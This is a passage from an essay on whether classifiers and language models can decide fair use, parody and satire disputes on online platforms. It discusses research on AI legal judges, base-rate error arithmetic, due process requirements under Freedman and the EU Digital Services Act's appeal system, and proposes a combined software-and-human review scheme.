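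He doubts that human supervision would solve these problems, because people would have to check every decision to find both wrongful removals and missed violations, and that would cancel the savings. This is only partly right, since a platform can estimate its error rates by checking a random sample, although doing so corrects only the mistakes in that sample.

Burk's main objection is that people would adjust their idea of fairness to the software. Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film, spent about a week uploading private test clips to learn which ones YouTube's system flagged. To avoid detection, he then adjusted the length of his clips, the order of his shots and even his choice of which studios' films to discuss. He also flipped some shots, although flipping them did not make his use of them any fairer.

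The classroom copying guidelines of 1976 described only the minimum that fair use allows, but employers and professional societies advised teachers to stay within them. Copyright owners then cited them in lawsuits as the boundary of fair use, and some courts relied on them. A classifier would probably have a stronger effect, because uploaders cannot ignore a block the way teachers can ignore a guideline.

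### The case for building fair use into the software

Elkin-Koren reached the opposite conclusion two years before Burk. She argues that if nobody builds fair use into the software that already sends notices, that software will enforce owners' rights and ignore users' rights. Having thousands of low-paid workers consider fair use for every notice would make the procedure impractical. A classifier can therefore be less accurate than a judge and still be an improvement, because the alternative is usually software that ignores fair use.

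She proposes training a system on decided cases, using the patterns that Beebe, Samuelson and Sag have found. The system would give each upload a score for the probability of fair use, and people would review the inconclusive ones. Courts would have the new job of deciding what error rate is acceptable and what score allows an owner to claim a good-faith belief that an upload is unlawful. She leaves open what an owner should do with a score of 34% or 69%.

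Yu agrees that fair use needs automation. He replies to Burk that artists change their work whenever the law changes, as musicians did after rulings on sampling. For him, the important question is whether software would make worse decisions than people do, or make bad decisions more often. This is a fair reply, but it does not fully answer the example of Zhou. Unlike a musician who shortens a sample after a court ruling, someone who flips a shot is responding to a technical weakness rather than a judgment about fairness.

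Yu's support comes with conditions. Lawyers would have to accept a high probability instead of a definite answer, as most people who decide without a court already do. The software's decisions would have to be provisional so that courts could correct them. Its designers would also have to cover the exceptions generously, because a minimal version could become the new limit, as the classroom guidelines did.

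He illustrates how this might work with two thresholds:

- If the probability of fair use is above 75%, the upload stays online.
- If it is below 50%, the platform blocks the upload.
- In between, the upload stays online, but a neutral account holds its income for a fixed period, such as six months or a year.

Holding the income would protect a comedian and a songwriter in a dispute over money, but it would do little for people who post jokes for free. The lower threshold would also block fair uploads. If the scores are accurate, four in ten uploads with a score of 40% are fair, and the platform would block those too. Yu notes that lawmakers could move the thresholds.

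The scores may not reflect how accurate classifiers would be on ordinary uploads, because court cases are an unusual sample. A program that labelled every recognised parody fair use would have been right in 88% of the parody cases in Beebe's data, without having learned when a parody takes too much from the original.

### What language models change

Language models weaken Burk's claim that fair use is too vague to program. A developer can describe the legal test in ordinary English, and a model can read the lyrics and report whether they mock the song or the mayor. A model with internet access could also look up what the mayor did last week. It still would not have access to private licences, and it would have to rely on the uploader for some facts, which gives uploaders a reason to lie.

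The hidden choices remain, but they move from computer code to written instructions. For example, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes PSALM, a system that uses a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, to compare two texts under EU copyright law. For parody, the model judges separately how clearly the new text evokes the original, how much it differs, how funny it is, how critical it is, and whether it strikes a fair balance. A final step combines the five answers into one of five verdicts, from "no parody" to "strong parody".

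The researchers chose the weights by their own judgment, giving the most to evocation and difference and the least to fair balance. *Deckmyn* has no such weights. Under *Deckmyn*, a text with no humour or mockery is not a parody, however clearly it evokes its source, but a weighted score can give it partial credit. Fair balance could also have decided the whole dispute in *Deckmyn* if the calendar conveyed a racist message.

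PSALM's pastiche test also shows that Burk was right to worry about frozen law. The test follows the opinion that the Advocate General gave before the CJEU decided *Pelham II*, and gives higher scores for artistic skill and for respectful tribute without criticism. The court then ruled that humorous or critical engagement can also be pastiche, and its definition does not include skill. A clumsy but critical pastiche could therefore meet the legal test and still get a low score from PSALM. Rewriting the instructions would be much less work than retraining an older system, but somebody has to notice that they are out of date.

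Burk's concern about who builds the software and how people respond to it still applies to better models. A system that is usually right may even influence people more, because they have less reason to question it.

### Tests on parody, satire and fair use

Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on 50 pairs of texts they had written for the test, five for each of ten legal or literary concepts. The model scored every pair five times. For each concept, at least 92% of the scores were close to what the researchers expected. Pastiche was one of the two concepts the model scored least accurately, partly because it sometimes rated the same tribute a strong pastiche and sometimes a weak imitation.

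The results show that a cheap model can follow detailed legal instructions consistently. They are not evidence that it agrees with courts, because the researchers supplied the expected answers and the parody result rests on only five pairs. The researchers say that legal experts still need to validate the scores. They also included only features that a reader could judge from limited excerpts, which leaves out most facts beyond the texts.

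*Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ho, Colby and Fisher, 2025) describes an American project to build an assistant for creators who face a takedown and cannot afford a lawyer. Fisher is the professor whose lecture Sony Music had removed. The assistant searches 209 fair use cases from 1976 to 2025, picks out what the judges wrote about each factor, and gives these passages to Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 model to help analyse the user's situation. The project suggests that Burk was too pessimistic to think that users would hardly ever help make such software.

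Ho and colleagues found that their search method returned more authoritative cases than an ordinary search for similar text. They used 20 complaints that had never led to a court ruling, so there were no correct outcomes to compare with the model's answers. Their method also ranks cases partly by how often later opinions cite them, which places *Warhol* too low for its importance because it is recent. A user could therefore get advice that relies too heavily on older law.

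Research on satire has concentrated on whether a text is satirical, which is a narrower question than whether it is lawful. Satirical news is hard to detect because it imitates real news and may signal the joke only through an absurd detail or a sarcastic tone. *WISE* (2025) describes detecting satirical news automatically as an open problem. In *Deceptive Humor* (2025), researchers asked models to grade humorous comments about false claims as low, medium or high in satire. Several older language models were right 37% to 42% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. One of them gave the lowest grade to a dry remark about a supposed "immunity booster", although the dataset labelled the remark highly satirical.

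Those models are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what software can do now. The kind of mistake they made is more informative, because a classifier that misses dry satire would fail the same writers the Texas Supreme Court wanted to protect in *New Times*.

All of these experiments used text, so they are weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle the villain mayor. It would have to identify the face, recognise that the ray gun is impossible and judge whether viewers would take the boast about bribery seriously. In a video, the joke may depend on a pause or a cut that a transcript would leave out.

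### Models beside human judges

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes a group of lawyers who say language models are already "good enough" for judges to consider using as assistants in real disputes, though the lawyers define "good enough" in different ways. One way to test such a claim is to give a model and human judges the same case.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and an appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI system Claude drafted and the two researchers edited. It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

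Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges gave some weight to whether the defendant was likeable, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture. In another experiment, participants had to decide which state's or country's law governed a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

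Consistency would be valuable on a platform, where two people who post nearly identical parodies should get the same answer. Ignoring sympathy would also help, since a video of dancing toddlers should not be treated better than an equally fair video by someone unpleasant. But Posner pointed out that law students apply the law in the same rigid way, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

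Following precedent strictly can lead to wrong decisions, particularly in fair use cases. A model that did so might well have presumed that commercial copying is unfair, as the appeals court did in *Campbell*. On a large platform, it would have repeated the mistake in every similar case until someone corrected it.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about parody. Its 31 judges were divided among four versions of the case, with about eight judges for each. The judges received the facts in writing, whereas a platform has to find out what a song is mocking and whether anyone licensed it.

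### How far people agree

Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its output with, and people often disagree about satire. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) asked three annotators to score 50 explanations of satirical news that a small language model had written. On a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement, their combined scores had a reliability of 0.78 for whether the model had identified the target of the satire, but only 0.36 for the quality of the explanation. By the standard conversion, the reliability of a single annotator's scores would be about 0.54 and 0.16.

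This is mildly encouraging for American copyright law, which separates parody from satire by their targets, but less so for anyone who wants to grade a classifier's reasons as well as its answers.

Agreement statistics can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), annotators judged whether satirical and ordinary sentences kept that character after being rewritten in a mix of languages. Agreement ranged from −0.02 for French to 0.32 for German, where 0 is the level expected by chance, yet the researchers reported few disputes. Both can be true because the statistic corrects for chance and can be very low when almost every answer is the same. If two people judge 100 sentences, both say "still satire" for 94 and disagree about the other six, they agree 94% of the time, but the statistic is slightly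 below zero.

Disagreement among lawyers limits the accuracy that a test can measure. Suppose each lawyer on a panel gives the majority's answer on a parody 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them will agree on about 82% of parodies. If one lawyer labels the test cases, a classifier that always gives the majority's answer will score only 90%. A classifier that scored 95% on that test would match that lawyer's habits better than the panel's view of the law.

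A more useful test would have several lawyers label each upload independently and report results for the disputed ones separately. It would also use court cases decided after the model's training, since a model may reproduce the outcome of *Campbell* from its training data. Developers have an interest in choosing easy tests, so it matters who runs them. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for public bodies to carry out independent testing of legal AI where funding allows, and names the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a candidate.

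### Why 95% accuracy can be excellent or useless

Suppose that all the labels are certain and a classifier is right about 95% of lawful uploads and 95% of unlawful ones. Its results still depend on the base rate *b*, the unlawful share of the uploads it examines. If *a* is its accuracy on each group, then:

share of removals that are correct = *ab* ÷ [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

The table compares a platform that scans every upload with one that examines only uploads that already match a registered work. The base rates are invented.

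| | All uploads | Matched uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 95% |
| Unlawful items removed | 950,000 | 90.25 million |
| Unlawful items left online | 50,000 | 4.75 million |
| Lawful items removed | about 50 million | 250,000 |
| Lawful items left online | about 949 million | 4.75 million |
| Share of removals that are correct | 1.9% | 99.7% |

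When the classifier scans all uploads, it removes about 53 lawful items for every unlawful one. There are so many lawful uploads that a 5% error rate produces far more mistakes than there are violations. For even half of the classifier's removals to be correct, it would have to identify 99.9% of lawful uploads as lawful.

Among matched uploads, nearly every removal is correct because the matching system has already selected a group in which unlawful copies are common. But a single accuracy figure is especially misleading here. A program that blocked every match would be 95% accurate overall, yet it would wrongly block every parody in the group. Among all uploads, a program that never removed anything would be 99.9% accurate while missing every unlawful copy.

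The figure of 250,000 is probably too low as well. Lawful uploads that match a registered work include parodies and reviews, which are harder to tell from unlawful copies than a typical holiday video is. If the classifier were right about only 60% of the lawful uploads that match, it would remove 2 million of them.

Given these numbers, it seems sensible to use a classifier to release material that a matching system would otherwise block. If a platform blocked every match, it would remove 5 million lawful uploads. The classifier would release 4.75 million of them, along with 4.75 million unlawful ones. People could then review these 9.5 million items, which at ten minutes each would take about 800 full-time reviewers. Checking the removals from the scan of all uploads would take more than 4,000 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time restoring lawful posts. The 250,000 lawful matches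 that the classifier failed to release would still need a complaints process.

A platform would have to measure its own base rates before relying on such a calculation, and some are much easier to measure than others. Lawyers could estimate the unlawful share of matches well by examining 10,000 random matches. But if the classifier had scanned everything and they examined 10,000 random items it had left online, they would expect to find an average of about 0.5 violations, too few to estimate how many it had missed.

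Complaints can also raise the base rate, but only if the people who complain are mostly right. Someone who reports a realistic nude of themselves is usually right, so a classifier that checks such reports should make few wrongful removals. But a mayor's campaign also has reason to report lawful ridicule. Suppose only 100 of its 1,000 complaints concern unlawful videos. The same classifier would remove 95 unlawful videos and 45 lawful ones, so about a third of its removals would be wrong.

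## Whether an accurate classifier would have the authority to decide

Accuracy alone gives nobody the power to settle a legal dispute. A copyright professor may predict judgments better than most judges do, but nobody has to obey the professor. The same would be true of a classifier that could analyze lyrics and video, look up the week's news, and match the decisions of a panel of judges about parody as often as the judges match one another's.

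The argument that the classifier would lack authority runs as follows:

1. Anyone who makes binding decisions about speech needs a mandate from the public.
2. The speaker must receive reasons and be able to contest them.
3. The decider must have no stake in the result.
4. The decisions must let the law develop through precedent.
5. Accuracy does not supply any of these things.
6. A classifier therefore has no authority to make binding decisions about speech, however accurate it is.

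The conclusion follows only if nothing else supplies what accuracy lacks. A legislature might appoint a classifier, for example, and an appeals process might provide the reasons. The conclusion also applies only to binding decisions, and platforms do not present most removals as legal judgments.

### Private choices and compelled removals

American law lets platforms reject content without a hearing, much as a newspaper can turn down a cartoon, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what its feed shows as protected expression. A platform that removes the mocking song because it dislikes parodies may have a bad policy, but it has not decided a legal question that belongs to a court.

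In Europe, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 formally enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rest removed content that someone had reported as illegal. The 99% figure may understate the law's influence, because a platform can ban unlicensed music in its terms and then remove a lawful parody under that ban.

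The argument about authority becomes stronger as the law leaves platforms less choice. Under section 512, a platform may leave a video online and risk paying damages. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. If a law required every platform to block whatever an approved classifier rejected, the state would be responsible for the blocking, even if a private company ran the software.

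### A public mandate

Judges have authority because somebody appointed them under a law, and a legislature could do the same for software. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new democratic republic in 2030. Its human legislators write the laws, and a state-sponsored language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions, so a musician could ask about a parody before recording it. Citizens of that republic could hardly complain that nobody had authorised Judge.AI. The need for a mandate therefore rules out only software that no public body has appointed. (The United States would face a further obstacle, because its Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure.)

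But a mandate to apply the law does not include changing it. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, warned that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes benefits systems in which programmers had embedded erroneous rules, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. The systems cut off people's benefits without explanation. Automating the law on parody could change it in a similar way, as PSALM's low weight for fair balance suggests.

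Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect lawmakers to enact goals instead of rules and standards. Machines would translate each goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, or "micro-directives", and show people which one applies to them. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for a particular stretch of road in fog. A musician who submitted a draft parody might learn that it could use 48 seconds of the original song. The law would then combine the clarity of rules with the flexibility of standards.

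Delegating decisions to a machine works best when the legislature can measure what it wants. For example, it could state the goal of a speed limit in deaths and hours of travel. Copyright law is supposed to reward songwriters and leave room for people who mock them, but Congress has never said how much lost income a parody can justify. Whoever chose that number for the machine would be making law, so the public mandate would have to cover the number as well as the software.

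### Reasons the speaker can contest

A parodist who learns only that a song scored 31% does not know what to argue against. If the platform explains that the lyrics mock the mayor and not the song, the parodist can point to a second verse that ridicules the chorus. Citron found that automated systems often failed to give people notice of the reasons for a decision. Hearings did not make up for this, because the officials who held them tended to presume that the computer was right.

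Citron also explains why courts may undervalue the remedy. American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by comparing the benefit of an extra safeguard with its cost, a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Working out how a computer system reached its decision is expensive the first time, but the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose an expert examination costs $1 million and each wrongful removal does $1,000 of harm. One speaker's case would not justify the expense, but if the same fault would remove 10,000 parodies, finding it would prevent $10 million of harm.

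Language models can at least write explanations. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposed judging such software by how persuasive its opinions are. If a program regularly won opinion-writing competitions against human judges, and its operators could protect it from hacking, Volokh would in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment lay behind its opinions. Persuasiveness is an attractive test because lawyers often disagree about hard cases, so there may be no agreed answer to check a machine against.

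For parody, this test is too easy to pass. A talented writer could defend almost any cover version as a comment on the original, and could argue the other side just as well. A program with the same skill could win the competition without being good at choosing between the two sides. Testers could check for this by changing the fact an opinion relies on. If the program rejected a song because its words mock the mayor, they could rewrite the words to mock the original song and run the program again. If it still rejects the song for the same reason, that reason did not determine the result.

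Having a person sign the opinion may not help much. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to review hearing transcripts and documents and recommend rulings on unemployment benefits. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling. The plan was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee little time to find what is missing from the draft.

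Many governments nevertheless want a person involved. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China and the United States among others that have endorsed some version of this right.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argued against a general right to have a human decide. Huq held that the limits on machine decisions should come from what prediction software can technically do, and that within those limits people usually need a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 songs it gives a 70% chance of being lawful are lawful. Huq's argument is a good reply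 to anyone who simply prefers humans, since a tired reviewer may do worse than a calibrated machine.

However, calibration is a property of the whole group, while each speaker's claim is about one song. The people who made the 70 lawful songs need a way to show that theirs are among them. That requires a decider, which in principle need not be human, that will consider a new argument and can change the result.

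### A neutral decider

Software has no personal relationships or career interests to bias it, and its decisions can be unaffected by whether a defendant is likeable, as GPT-4o's were. But someone has to choose the score at which a platform removes an upload, and that person's employer may have a large stake in the choice.

Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $1 in lost goodwill, while a missed violation costs it $9 in expected damages. The platform saves money by removing everything with more than a 10% chance of being unlawful. It would remove a video that its perfectly calibrated classifier considered 85% likely to be lawful. A judge who had the same estimate but thought both mistakes equally bad would keep the video online, so the bias comes entirely from the platform's threshold.

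The premise about neutrality is therefore sound, but it applies to whoever sets the threshold and designs the tests. A public body could do both without writing the software. It would also need to be independent of the government of the day, because ministers and mayors have an interest in what people say about them too.

### A way for the law to develop

Many people with legal authority never set precedents. A jury gives no reasons, and few people outside the case hear of a small-claims ruling. It is therefore too much to demand that every decider set precedents. Most cases don't need to set one, as long as some disputes reach a court that explains its decision and sets a binding precedent.

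Software could reduce that supply, because judges would see fewer examples of new uses if a classifier ended nearly every dispute. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes a similar effect from Supreme Court instructions that discourage lower courts from turning a standard into more specific rules. It concludes that such instructions cut lower courts out of lawmaking and make it harder for the Supreme Court to refine its own standards. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) warns that combining human and machine judgment could lock the law in place.

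The meaning of "pastiche" in EU law was unsettled until Kraftwerk and Moses Pelham had spent decades in court over a two-second music sample. If a classifier had settled their dispute quickly, both sides would have saved a lot of money, but later musicians who used samples would have had no definition to rely on.

### What *Freedman* would require of a compulsory filter

American constitutional law has dealt with compulsory screening before. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman deliberately showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and a court convicted him. His case took two years to reach the Supreme Court, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. In 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a system like Maryland's is constitutional only with these safeguards:

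- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Before a court has ruled, the state may restrain the film only to preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest period compatible with sound judicial procedure.
- The law must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Maryland's law had none of them. After a refusal, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade the court that the film was protected, and could not show it in the meantime. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film ordinance partly because it did not assure a prompt judicial decision.

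A law that made platforms block uploads before publication would resemble Maryland's film censorship law. If the *Freedman* safeguards applied, the state could not leave it to the uploader to go to court, and it could not defend the law by showing that its classifier was as accurate as a judge. The justices required a court ruling partly because someone whose job is to censor may care less about free expression than a judge does.

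These safeguards would be almost impossible to provide at scale. If the filter blocked a million uploads a year, someone would have to promptly file up to a million lawsuits, and federal courts issue only a few dozen fair use opinions a year. A legislature that wanted a compulsory filter would probably have to limit it to material that needs no new judgment, such as exact copies of a file that a court has already found unlawful.

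It is unclear how far courts would extend *Freedman* in this direction. Maryland's censors were government officials who screened every film, whereas copyright owners are private parties who enforce their own rights, often after publication. The comparison is closest for a filter that the state requires and that acts before anyone complains. It is weaker for notice and takedown, although a bill like NO FAKES, which lets a platform ignore a valid counter-notice, also has the fault of leaving speech offline without a court ruling. *Freedman*'s safeguards do not apply to a filter that a platform adopts voluntarily.

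European judges have been more willing to accept automatic blocking before a court rules, as the CJEU did when it upheld Article 17 of the copyright directive. They rely more on safeguards within the platform, and the EU has since extended such safeguards to most kinds of moderation.

### The answer in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain every moderation decision and offer an internal complaint procedure, as heise online's *50 million times right* describes. In the explanation, called a statement of reasons, the platform must identify the legal or contractual ground and say whether it used automated means. Platforms may use software to help with complaints, but they may not decide them solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the process.

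Users who lose can sue or go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Legislators made the decisions non-binding because they feared a binding system would privatise the courts. The EU thus left binding decisions to courts, while giving users reasons and a second opinion.

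Some of the cases discussed so far fall outside this system in practice. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, decides whether a platform followed its own policies. It does not take copyright or impersonation disputes, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so the user with the mocking song would have to go elsewhere. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, handles complaints about illegal content, including deepfakes, so it might take the villain mayor's case.

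Appeals can also take too long. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. If a platform removed the villain video ten days before an election and the creator complained at once, a decision that took the average time would arrive almost eight weeks after the vote.

Dispute bodies also do little to develop the law. Their decisions bind nobody, and they almost certainly cannot refer a question to the CJEU as the German court did in *Pelham II*, because only national courts and tribunals have that power.

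### What the reversal rates show

Platforms publish figures on complaints, and Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up those from the largest platforms for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

| Decisions | Number | Share against the platform |
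|---|---|---|
| Internal appeals, first two years (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints, July to December 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| All outside bodies, July to December 2025 (Maynard) | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre, April 2025 to March 2026, content reviewed (Appeals Centre Europe) | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre, same year, removed content only (Appeals Centre Europe) | nearly 600 | 52% |
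| Appeals Centre, October 2025 to September 2026, content reviewed (Appeals Centre Europe) | not given | 74% |

As with Content ID disputes, people choose which decisions to challenge, so none of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. The 85.5% figure is especially misleading. When a platform fails to supply the disputed content, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026. It decided against platforms 88% of the time when those defaults are included, compared with 59% in cases where its staff saw the content.

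Even the 59% figure mostly concerns content that platforms left online, and three organisations that report hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes. The 52% figure for removed content is more relevant to satirists, but it covers everything from nudity to restricted goods. The Appeals Centre mentions satire that automated systems had removed but doesn't say how often this happened.

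The outcomes of internal complaints vary just as much. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of cases and YouTube in only 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, or its reviewers may be less willing to admit them. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%, but that rate reflects product listings more than speech. YouTube decided about 7 million complaints and penalised users about 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing plainly unfounded ones. Such penalties can stop spam but may also discourage people with good cases.

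Winning a dispute may change nothing. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the hate speech disputes and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In the year to September 2026, it asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

Fees may weaken the system further. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec, in which an outside dispute process made a provider's decisions more accurate. The outside decisions bound the provider, and complainants got their fee back only if they won. The real system is non-binding and free to users, so the result does not carry over. Users also choose which body hears their case, so each body has a reason to attract them with low fees and possibly with favourable decisions. Sullivan and colleagues work with an industry group of platforms that would benefit from fewer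 disputes, but their point about incentives is reasonable. A fee would also deter someone with one short parody and no income from it, so the point does not establish that users should pay.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) found that the system was operating and developing but had problems with fees, information exchange and the implementation of decisions. On 4 December the Commission opened a public consultation on both internal complaints and outside disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

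### Overseeing the system or the single decision

Improving appeals might be the wrong goal. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticises the common picture of moderation as an online court that applies rules to one post after another. That picture leads regulators to give users more and more individual procedures. Douek wants regulators to look at decisions made before any particular post appears, such as where to set a classifier's threshold.

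*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how platforms moved away from treating each post as a right that trumps other interests. They now balance interests across the whole system and think in probabilities. Since mistakes are inevitable, a platform has to choose which kind to make more often, and Douek thinks it should do so openly.

Auditing a random sample of removals can give a more reliable estimate of how many were wrongful than any number of appeals. Suppose a platform removes 50 million uploads a year and lawyers examine a random 10,000. If they find that 3% of the sample were wrongful removals, the platform probably made about 1.5 million of them, give or take 170,000. With three lawyers each spending ten minutes on every upload, the audit would take 5,000 hours, or the work of two or three people for a year.

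But the same audit would identify only 300 wrongly removed works. The platform could restore those, while the other 1.5 million or so would remain offline, and an error rate of only 3% would be little comfort to their makers. Because the right to speak is an individual one, a person can insist on a correct decision even when the system performs well on average.

This objection does not defeat Douek's view, but it limits what system-level oversight can replace. Audits find faults that affect people who never complain, and appeals give a remedy to those who do. Oversight based only on error rates is also risky, because platforms will lower their thresholds for removal if a regulator penalises missed violations heavily and rarely asks about wrongful removals. A judge may never review that change, since the regulator never ordered anyone to remove a particular joke.

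The DSA uses both methods. Large platforms must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to freedom of expression, and outside auditors examine their safeguards. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet built an AI tool for searching them. A short table of error rates for parody and satire would be more useful to a satirist than these documents.

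### A combined scheme

A workable scheme would let software do most of the sorting without giving it the last word:

1. **Sorting.** The classifier leaves an upload online if it has a plausible claim to an exception. It blocks at once only material such as near-complete copies and realistic nudes of real people.
2. **Human decision.** If either side contests the result, a trained person decides within a few days and gives reasons. The reviewer sees the upload and both sides' arguments before seeing the classifier's score.
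3. **Audits.** Independent lawyers examine random samples of removed and remaining uploads, including those that nobody disputed. They take extra samples near the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, and publish separate error rates for parody and satire.
4. **Precedent.** Courts hear appeals and a few test cases on recurring questions. After a ruling, the platform changes the classifier's instructions and runs it again on similar uploads that it removed earlier.

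The mocking song would stay online while a reviewer listened to the words. The depiction of the mayor as a villain would also stay online, and if the mayor complained, the reviewer would focus on the boast about bribery and ignore the ray gun. The nude would come down immediately despite its caption, but its creator could still ask a person to check whether it was realistic and showed someone identifiable.

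The classifier's answer is provisional under this scheme, so it needs much less authority than a court judgment. A neutral party would still need to oversee the platform's threshold, and a court could overrule everyone else.

### Where the combined scheme could fail

Human review does little good if reviewers just follow the classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European data protection law lacks guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. If 10,000 wrongly blocked parodies reach reviewers who side with the classifier nine times out of ten, 9,000 stay blocked. A platform could measure how often reviewers defer to the classifier by mixing in cases where the right answer is known and the score shown is deliberately wrong. Reviewers would also need enough time, which for some songs will be more than five minutes.

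Running the classifier again after a ruling helps people whose works resemble the test case, but it does little for someone whose joke is unlike anything else. That person must still notice the mistake and complain. If AI-written complaints overwhelm the reviewers, the platform may add penalties that also deter honest users.

Courts may not get the cases they need to clarify the law, because a rightsholder who expects to lose can drop a claim before trial, as Universal might have done with Lenz. Public funding for test cases would help, but somebody would have to choose them fairly. Programmers or lawyers would still have to translate even a clear precedent into the classifier's instructions, which raises Citron's problem again. Publishing those instructions would let outsiders check them, but it would also show people how to get around them.

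Audits can also miss changes in what people choose to make. If musicians shorten their jokes to get past the classifier, as Burk feared, a sample of uploads may show very few mistakes because it no longer includes the more ambitious parodies.

Getting anyone to adopt the scheme would also be difficult in the United States. Platforms and perhaps users would raise First Amendment objections to a law that compelled it, and a court might apply *Freedman* to the automatic blocking. A platform could adopt the scheme voluntarily without meeting the *Freedman* safeguards, but could also abandon it as soon as the reviewers became too expensive.
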